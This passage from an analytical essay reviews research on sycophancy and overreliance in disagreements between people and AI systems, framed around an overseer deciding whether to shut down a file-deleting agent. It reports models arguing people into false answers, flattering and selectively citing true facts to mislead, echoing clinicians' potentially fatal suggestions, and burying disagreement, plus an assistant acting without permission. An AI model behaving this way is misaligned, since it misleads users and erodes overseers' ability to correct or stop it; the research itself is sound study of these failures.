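| AI adviser, Experiment 1, final | 76% | 82% | 0.93 |
| AI adviser, all experiments, first | 82% | 60% | 1.37 |
| AI adviser, Experiment 4, final | 78% | 63% | 1.24 |
| Human adviser, Experiment 4, final | 65% | 33% | 1.97 |

Being persuaded by another person was better evidence that an answer was correct than being persuaded by a model. That may be because people argue badly for things they don't believe. The human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves.

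Participants' initial confidence made a large difference. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 50% confident in their answer would give it up about equally often whether it was right (82%) or wrong (83%). At 90% confidence, they would give up 60% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones. If someone that confident switches, the odds that the adviser is right rise by a factor of about 1.3. If she holds out, the odds that she is right rise by a factor of about 1.7, because people with right answers held out 40% of the time and people with wrong ones 23%. Her refusal is therefore stronger evidence than her agreement, as it is with an agent that gives in too easily.

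A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that people defer more when they are unsure. Its 27 participants took the AI system's answer in 82% of disagreements when they were least confident in their own and in 36% when they were most confident. However, confidence is a poor reason to reject an AI's answer unless the person also knows the subject. On the questions used by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

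The adviser sometimes conceded too, despite its instructions, and its concessions were far more informative about which answer was true. Models conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. An overseer is unlikely to get such a clear signal from her own agent. Nearly half of the concessions concerned a single question about sourdough, and GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had also assigned the models their positions, and giving up an assigned position is different from giving up an answer the model reached itself.

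Several features of the design made persuasion easy. Most participants were undergraduates, they earned nothing for being right, and the questions were so hard that they got only about half of them right before any advice. Each question also had only two options, so a participant persuaded to give up one answer had to choose the other. An agent trying to clear disk space, with no orders to win the argument, would probably change fewer minds. It is less clear that the likelihood ratios would improve, because an agent that has made an honest mistake can defend it fluently, and the overseer may know as little about the folder as the students knew about physics.

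### Confidence, length and tone

If people can't see whether an answer is right, they have to judge it by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how accurately people do this. They showed participants answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They also recorded the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

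In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's ratings were higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities contained some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the explanations people read.

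The researchers then varied how long the explanations were (long, short or very short) and whether they opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that supports "all duplicates" with three paragraphs about its matching procedure may therefore seem more reliable than one that uses a single line, even if both ran the same check.

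Steyvers and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the model's wording happened to match its internal probability. People were better at judging which answers to trust in those cases, but their own final answers were no more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted.

A model can seem sure without emphatic language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual people hard trivia questions with the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied less on replies that hedged, but they relied more on plain statements than on emphatic ones. Models mostly make plain statements when nobody has asked about their confidence. The same people were more likely to ignore expressions of doubt in Japanese, where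 such phrases are common, than in English.

When models do express confidence, it is a weak guide to whether they are right. Rathi and colleagues found errors in 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers, and in 39% and 49% of those from two Llama models. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number. An overseer who asks for a number because it seems more precise might get a less honest answer.

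Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of four options. Only one option could be correct, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243% when the user had proposed the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared to come from the model. An agent may therefore be more confident in its own claim about the folder than in the same claim from somebody else.

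Training seems to be one cause. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfident language to preference training, because the people who compared answers tended to rate those that expressed uncertainty lower. If so, preference training, which may encourage a model to agree with users, could also encourage it to sound sure when it disagrees.

More hedging would not solve this by itself. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers but were no more accurate. In another experiment, people accepted more of the recommendations that came with a high confidence score, as they should, but their decisions didn't improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI system, so their own judgment was no better when its score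 was low.

People can also feel surer of their own decisions when an AI system is more certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an increase of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This effect is small, and it did not depend on whether the system explained itself.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar effect in a more open-ended task. They had people plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly gave some of them a plan written by a language model. Those who saw the plan were more confident in the AI system and in themselves. The researchers had deleted an important step from every AI-written plan, and people who relied on the plans tended to miss it. Their own plans were longer, which may have made the missing step harder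 to notice.

Friendliness also affects how often people agree with a chatbot's wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people use a chatbot that gave wrong answers to three of six factual questions. One version was neutral, and the other added emojis and remarks such as "Amazing question!" to the same answers. People agreed with the friendly version's wrong answers more often. Everyone could search the web with one click, but some people checked every answer while others checked none. Whether they checked depended mostly on their existing attitude to chatbots, and hardly on the answer in front of them.

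### Agreement among several advisers

An overseer who doubts one agent might consult others. In an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people went along with a unanimous group's plainly wrong answer in 37% of trials. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people conform to a panel of AI advisers in a similar way. Besides the single adviser described above, they used panels of three and five advisers, and each panel member was right 70% of the time. People saw the members' predictions and explanations one after another.

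Having three advisers instead of one improved accuracy on two of the three kinds of prediction. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and typical accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

How much the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. When all three gave the same wrong prediction about income, people who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When one of the three dissented, people kept the right answer 60% of the time. But dissent also weakened good advice. People with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46% of the time when it was split. When a panel of five split three to two, its advice no longer improved accuracy.

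People had some reason to defer to a unanimous panel, because the panels were right more often when they agreed. Agreement was a useful sign because the advisers had learned from different random samples of the data and made partly different mistakes. An overseer who consulted three copies of the file-clearing agent, all reading the same corrupt index, would feel just as inclined to defer but have much less reason to.

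### Disagreement that readers miss

An overseer can also believe an agent agrees with her even after it has told her she is wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models correct false statements. The researchers wrote requests in which a student or a professor mentioned something false while asking for search terms or papers on the subject. They sent these to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages.

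The models pushed back in 65% of their replies, but typically fewer than half of those replies said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29% of all replies, the models mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and usually put the praise first. The replies averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. Professors tended to get fewer direct corrections than students, which suggests that an overseer, who also has authority, may get fewer too.

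To see what readers take from such replies, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements, then read a model's reply to each and rated the statement again. One group read replies that rejected the statements outright, another read only indirect disagreement, a third read praise followed by indirect disagreement, and a fourth read only praise.

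Among English and German speakers, only outright rejections reliably lowered the ratings. These speakers rated the false statement inaccurate about 29% of the time after indirect disagreement. After outright rejection, the figure rose only to 47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers. Oddly, only replies that began with praise reliably corrected the Chinese speakers. The researchers offer no firm explanation, though the Chinese speakers were more educated on average.

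The participants had to pick search terms from each reply, so many may have skimmed past the correction. Someone with a stake in the answer might read more carefully. But an overseer reading a long status message may only be checking whether the job is finished. Suppose the agent writes that the overseer's concern about the second folder is sensible, describes its matching procedure at length, and adds near the end that the risk "may be somewhat overstated". She could easily conclude that the agent agrees with her.

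Neither has given way in that case, so this is not false agreement in the strict sense. But she will treat the agent's reply as support for her decision, and the agent will never press the point if it assumes she has understood.

### Rejecting good advice

People also often ignore AI advice that would have helped them, so these results don't show that people should trust AI systems less across the board. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants predicted reoffending with a single adviser, they accepted only 36% of the right advice when their own answer was wrong, though they kept 73% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. On the dating questions, copying the single adviser every time would have scored 70%, while the typical participant who also used their own judgment scored 64%.

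Steyvers and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale. Their participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants distrusted the chatbot by default because they assumed the questions were too hard for it.

Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial's results don't show which explanation is right.

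Advice has helped in more limited tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that advice may help more in these tasks because people can check it more easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked area in seconds, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an overseer will use an agent's advice better when the agent names a backup copy she can open than when it judges the folder safe overall.

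Deferring without checking can also be rational. Suppose that on questions about duplicate files the overseer is right 60% of the time and the agent 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The agent alone is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the overseer alone with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. An overseer who always insisted on her own view would therefore be wrong in six out of seven disagreements.

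The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were in a similar position at the start. They got about half of the questions right alone, and in most people's experience a leading AI model does better than that on school physics. It was reasonable for them to switch to the model's answer in the first conversation, but that answer was wrong because the researchers had told the model to argue for wrong answers.

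The calculation changes when the overseer knows something that the agent can't see. If she has read the lawyers' order and is right about such folders 95% of the time, the agent is right in only about a third of their disagreements, and she should keep to her own judgment however sure the agent sounds. To know which case she is in, she needs a record of how often each of them has been right.

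## How the two failures feed each other

Experiments on caving and on overreliance usually fix the position of one side of the conversation. Lee's objection uses the same words whatever the model answers, and the advisers in the persuasion experiments argued for answers the researchers had assigned. In a shutdown conversation, both the person and the AI can change their positions, and each can mistake the other's yielding for evidence.

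Suppose the overseer half remembers a failed backup and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second folder holds the only copies of some records. She writes that she is a little worried about the backups. The agent has no record of a failure, but it replies that "incomplete backup coverage is a significant risk for this folder". It has only restated her worry in more technical language, but she takes it for something the agent found. In her next message, she states as fact that the backup was incomplete. The agent now has a firm claim from the person in charge, so it answers that the files should count as unique until somebody proves otherwise, and by then she is sure that they are.

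The agent would have written much the same replies if every backup had succeeded, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and she should still be at 30%. If she instead treats each reply as three times more likely when she is right than when she is wrong, three replies raise her confidence from 30% to 56%, then 79%, then 92%.

The loop can also start with the agent. It guesses that the backup index is complete and says so without hedging. The overseer defers and begins her next message with "Since the index is complete". The agent relies almost entirely on the text of the conversation, which now appears to contain confirmation from someone who knows the servers. Its next answer can be firmer, which makes her more likely to defer again.

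### Who yields and who was right

The table sets out how a disagreement over one yes-or-no claim can end. Cells with the same letter look identical in the transcript.

| Who gives way | The overseer's view was right | The agent's view was right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after stating its view | Agent's mistake corrected (A) | Correct answer dropped (A) |
| The overseer | Correct view dropped (B) | Overseer's mistake corrected (B) |
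| The agent, before stating its view | Right plan, but no second check (C) | Warning never given (C) |
| Neither | Open disagreement (D) | Open disagreement (D) |

A reviewer with the full transcript can usually tell an A cell from a B cell. She can't tell the two A cells apart, because the difference depends on what is in the folder. The C cells are even harder to identify, because they also look just like a conversation in which the agent checked the backups and independently reached the overseer's view. The overseer who half-remembered a backup was in a C cell from her first message.

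### A loop with a perfectly rational user

It would be natural to blame the overseer for counting her own opinion twice. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that careful reasoning isn't enough to protect her. They wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations, and they simulated a user who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. The question has two possible answers, one true and one false, and each round has four steps:

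1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she gives the false answer a 70% chance, she voices it seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability *π* it makes whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and it will invent a result if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
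4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports a random true fact.

The parameter *π* is the chatbot's degree of sycophancy. The user starts at even odds. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5, so each report should shift her odds by a factor of 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false answer once the reports for it outnumber the reports for the true one by twelve. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of *π* and counted how often the user ever reached that point.

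This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher at *π* = 0.1 and kept rising with *π*, reaching one half at *π* = 1.

The reason is visible in the chance that the next report supports the false answer. If *q* is the probability she currently gives that answer, the chance is

$$\pi q+(1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac25.$$

At *π* = 0.8, a user at even odds hears support for the false answer 48% of the time. If chance has raised her confidence in that answer to 90%, she hears support for it 80% of the time, and if chance has lowered it to 10%, only 16% of the time. Once her confidence passes a tipping point just under 53%, the next report is more likely than not to push her further toward the false answer, so two users with the same chatbot and the same reasoning can end up certain of opposite things. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical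 model, adds the user's liking for flattery and also produces two competing interpretations, one of them delusional, between which her opinion can switch.

At *π* = 1, the reports no longer depend on the facts. Half of the users become certain of the false answer, and the other half become certain of the true one without having any better grounds.

Invented facts do some of this damage even without flattery. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of *π* above zero. Random inventions don't follow the user's opinion, so they don't build on each other.

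It is unclear how sycophantic real models are on this scale. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate 50% to 70%, based on the SycEval benchmark. But SycEval counts changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites the benchmark's overall rate as 58.2%, with 14.7% for changes from right to wrong, so the estimate may be well off in either direction.

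### Truthful chatbots and warned users

As a possible fix, Chandra and colleagues tried a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose the one that best suited the user's opinion. It misled fewer users, but the share it misled still rose with *π*.

A chatbot can mislead a user fairly effectively just by selecting which true facts to mention. A random fact favors the false answer 40% of the time, but if the chatbot can choose between two facts, at least one favors it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the chatbot always flatters and never lies, the tipping point is about 71%, compared with 50% when it can invent facts. A user needs a longer run of bad luck to reach the higher tipping point, but after that, true statements are enough to keep her past it. The file-clearing agent could do the same by mentioning the one log entry that fits the overseer's worry and leaving out the forty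 that don't.

The other fix is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues told them exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its reports, but left them to work out how sycophantic theirs was. Far fewer of these users became certain of the false answer. The rate was still above the impartial baseline for values of *π* from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell from 0.6 upward, because constant flattery is easy to spot. Moderate flattery is harder to spot, and users keep learning from a source that is sometimes honest.

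When the two fixes were combined, a truthful but selective chatbot misled warned users more often than one that invented things, probably because suspicious users find selective truths harder to detect than inventions. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses what to present.

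Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, reach a related conclusion from a different model. Their AI adviser knows more than the person and cares about being accurate, but it also cares about how well off she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information. Those who understand it can subtract the predictable part, but they still learn less, because the tilt makes the adviser's messages depend less on the facts. The distortion matters most when a person's beliefs differ from what she would like to believe. Egorov and Sonin had politics in mind, but an overseer who badly wants the disk space today and suspects that the folder is unsafe is in the same position.

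### The rule-discovery experiment

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* includes both a proof and an experiment on what happens when a chatbot picks its examples to fit the user's guess. Let *p*(*h*) be the user's belief in hypothesis *h*. She names a hypothesis *h*\*, drawn from those beliefs, and the chatbot replies with an example *d* that it generates as if *h*\* were true. She takes the example for a fair sample and updates. Averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the examples she might get, her new belief in *h* is

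$$\sum_d \frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*)=p(h).$$

The sum over *h*\* equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel and leave her starting belief. If 10 users in 100 would have named the right hypothesis before talking to the chatbot, about 10 will name it afterwards. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her guess and grows surer of it.

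The experiment used a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got another sequence. Every chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with different instructions for different groups.

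| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot (bottom row) found the rule no more often than people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. In another group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, including the one between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it, but not the gap between the ordinary chatbot and random numbers.

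None of the chatbots needed to lie, since a sequence such as 8, 10, 12 satisfies both "goes up by two" and the true rule. The participants just didn't see sequences that would have surprised them. Most people who saw random numbers didn't find the rule either, but their confidence fell sharply. They at least knew they hadn't found it, which is a much safer position for an overseer.

The game had low stakes and took about five minutes. Of the people who saw random numbers, 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. If the people who left were the most confused, the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of random numbers. It also isn't certain that sycophancy explains the ordinary chatbot's responses, since it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it.

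### Echoes in medical diagnosis

The participants in that game could at least see that the chatbot was responding to their guesses. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied a kind of echo that is harder to notice. They gave 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 variants of eight models, where a variant is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Each variant listed likely diagnoses and next steps for the patient 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's diagnoses and next steps attached, and 20 times with those of a misleading clinician. The misleading clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, and the next steps were plausible beginner's errors. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

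The models mimicked the clinician anyway. When they saw only the case, 65.8% of their answers shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list. After they had seen that list, 93.5% did. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. A doctor who reads such an answer finds her own ideas in an analysis presented as independent. Some of them would have appeared even if the model hadn't seen her list, but she can't tell which ones from the answer.

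With expert input, all 21 model variants included the right diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Lopez and colleagues caution that the right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model could gain a lot just by copying. Misleading input lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 variants. GPT-4o fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. More reasoning cut GPT-5's loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but it had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

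The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Many of these steps appeared inconsistently across runs, so Lopez and colleagues tried keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of them. Averaged over all variants, this filter reduced the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps. It would still have missed about 30% of the potentially fatal steps for GPT-4o, which repeated them in more than half of its runs.

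To check that the effect wasn't an artifact of tidy, constructed input, Lopez and colleagues also used 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps that 28 practicing clinicians had written in an earlier study. When the submissions included the key diagnosis and steps, the share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. The model therefore echoed real input more than constructed input. But this part of the study covered only six cases and one model, GPT-4o, which was among the most easily led. The clinicians had also submitted their reasoning only once and never argued with the model's reply.

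### When the clinician argues back

Lopez and colleagues simulated the arguments separately. A model picked a diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then gave reasons for a different one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a tempting wrong one if the model was right. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a switch.

| Model | Switched when it was wrong | Switched when it was right | Likelihood ratio |
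|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |

Lopez and colleagues call models that nearly always switch conformist and models that rarely switch dogmatic. Neither kind helps a clinician who hopes the model will both catch her mistakes and accept her corrections. But a change of mind is much more informative when it comes from the stubborn GPT-5 than from the other models. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance she is right and argues with an agent that switches at GPT-5's rates. If she persuades it, she could raise her estimate to about 63%. If it refuses, she should lower her estimate only to about 25%, because the agent also sticks to nearly three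 quarters of its mistakes. If the agent had GPT-4o's rates, persuading it would give her no reason to change her estimate.

Giving reasons didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-5 without reasoning dropped 45.7% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician explained the wrong one, and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, dropping 42.9% after an explanation and 73.9% after a bare assertion. It may evaluate an argument when given one and otherwise defer to the clinician, but Lopez and colleagues couldn't confirm this. An overseer who keeps her objection short to avoid influencing the agent may therefore influence it more.

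Telling the model that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning worked better. Lopez and colleagues added this statement before her notes in tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes, and they still benefited from an expert's notes. Misleading notes had lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the admission of doubt raised it to 73.0%. Telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced had a similar effect. Across these measures, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and GPT-5 remained the hardest to correct.

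So the overseer would probably do better to write "I half remember a failed backup, and I may be wrong" than to state the failure as fact. However, Parikh found that nearly every model agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with a confident "right?", which is some evidence against this advice. Models may treat "maybe?" as a request for reassurance and a warning that the notes may contain errors as a request to check them, but no experiment has compared the two directly. Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the model's own answer before giving it the clinician's, at least with conformist models. That would move a conversation out of the cells marked C, because the agent would have recorded its own view before it could adopt the overseer's.

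### The loop in real chat logs

Lopez and colleagues didn't measure whether the echoes changed any doctor's mind, so their study covers half of the loop. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) had data on both halves for *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, many of whom believed that the chatbot was conscious. A separate language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion.

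Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over the following turns. The effect can run from person to chatbot, from chatbot to person, or from either to their own later messages. A version without the chatbot-to-person effect fitted the logs much worse, which is evidence against the view that the chatbots merely reflected what people already believed.

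The person's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, halving in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the person was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while each of the other three influences, including the person's on themselves, raised the odds of a delusional message by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

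This means the overseer may need to push only once. After the agent has written that backup coverage is incomplete, the sentence stays in the conversation, and the agent may keep its later messages consistent with it even if she stops insisting. If she then has doubts and asks whether the risk is real, the agent may say yes only because that is consistent with what it wrote ten minutes earlier.

These were extreme cases, mostly from people who had come forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. An experiment to establish cause and effect would be unethical, so the analysis relies on the order of the messages. The labels were also imperfect, and human raters often disagreed about them.

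Experiments with ordinary participants have found milder loops. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports on 1,401 people whose biases grew more when they interacted with AI systems than when they interacted with other people, often without their noticing. The AI systems tended to exaggerate biases, and people's view of AI added to the effect.

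### When advice pulls people back

The strongest evidence against a general loop comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the decision for a few minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

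The chatbot was sycophantic in that it agreed with people, flattered them, and drew 62% of the considerations it raised from the side they were already leaning towards. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, they ended up about one standard deviation apart, and the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked for a forecast, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to push people further the way they were leaning.

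In a further condition, the researchers instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the narrowing disappeared, leaving people about as far apart as those who had talked to nobody. Sycophancy did push people towards their first inclination, but the ordinary chatbot's useful content outweighed that effect. Worryingly, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, while apparently improving their accuracy less.

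Conlon and Schwardmann found little demand for extra flattery, since participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, found that sycophancy made users trust and rely on the models more. It also found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Its subject was personal conflict, in which people have more personally at stake than in a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could do more harm in such areas.

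### How far this carries over to a shutdown conversation

These results probably differ from those of the rule-discovery game because the chatbot had more to offer. In the game, it could only supply another sequence, which taught people nothing if it fitted their guess. In the economic decisions, more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and people may not have thought of them before. An agent that has read the backup logs is more like the chatbot in the economic decisions, while one with no record of the backup can do little except rephrase the overseer's worry.

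Shutdown conversations are also short, and four messages leave little time for a spiral. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, three supportive reports raise a user's confidence from 50% to 77%, and she needs at least twelve to reach 99%. But an overseer doesn't have to be 99% sure before she acts, and a single claim about a failed backup can change her confidence far more than one of the simulation's weak facts would.

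The overseer can also open the folder to check, while the simulated user has no other source. This is the biggest reason to expect less trouble in her case than in the simulation. But the folder helps only with questions that a file can answer, and she may not bother to look once the agent has agreed with her.

The medical results are closer to her situation, since a clinician and a model pool partial knowledge under pressure. But they come from polished arguments on famous cases and from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the doctors weren't deciding whether to switch the model off. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which an overseer and an agent discuss whether to shut the agent down and both are free to change their minds.

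## What false agreement costs in a shutdown decision

False agreement does no harm when the view the two sides settle on happens to be right. The overall harm depends on how often the abandoned view was better, and on how much was at stake in those cases. The file-deletion example by Garber and colleagues, in which a person and her AI assistant each know half of what matters, is simple enough that we can calculate this harm exactly.

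### The File Deletion Game

The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that works is worth 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on the faster version 2.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 is worth −1, and modern code on version 1.0 is worth −5. Switching the assistant off is worth zero.

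Each side first forms a view based only on what it knows. If the person has version 1.0, she has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5, so she would switch the assistant off. If she has version 2.0, she could gain 5 or lose 1, so she would let it run the code. An assistant with legacy code could gain 3 or lose 1, so it recommends running it. With modern code, its possible gain and loss cancel out, and we can suppose it then recommends against running it.

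| Version and code | Value if the code runs | They pool what they know | The assistant endorses her view | She follows the assistant's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, legacy | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 1.0, modern | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0, legacy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.0, modern | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three conversations end in agreement, but the first is worth twice as much as the second and four times as much as the third. Garber and colleagues report a value of 1 for an assistant that always waits for the person and tells her nothing, so an assistant that endorses whatever she already thinks is worth no more than a silent one. The calculations for pooling and yielding, here and below, extend their published example.

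Yielding can also be partial. Suppose the person speaks first. She wants to run the code only on version 2.0, so her opening view reveals her version and the assistant can work out the right decision. If its code is modern, she is right and it should agree. If its code is legacy, she is wrong on either version and it should object. Suppose it yields with probability *q* when it should object. The pair then lose 3 on version 1.0 and 1 on version 2.0, and each case comes up a quarter of the time:

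$$\text{value}=2-q\cdot\frac{3+1}{4}=2-q.$$

If the assistant speaks first, its recommendation reveals its code. The person should then object only on version 2.0, where the assistant wrongly recommends running legacy code and wrongly recommends against modern code. If she yields with probability *r* when she should object, they lose 1 in the first case and 5 in the second:

$$\text{value}=2-r\cdot\frac{1+5}{4}=2-1.5\,r.$$

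Without talking, the pair's best plan is for the assistant to wait only when its code is modern, which is worth 1.75. A conversation is worth less than that if the assistant yields more than a quarter of the time, or if the person yields more than a sixth of the time. If she yields more than two thirds of the time, she would do better to ignore the assistant and decide alone. Many of the models and people in the experiments described earlier gave way more often than that, though they were answering exam questions, not deciding about files. Under the silent plan, however, the assistant sometimes acts without permission, which an overseer may not accept however much the plan is worth.

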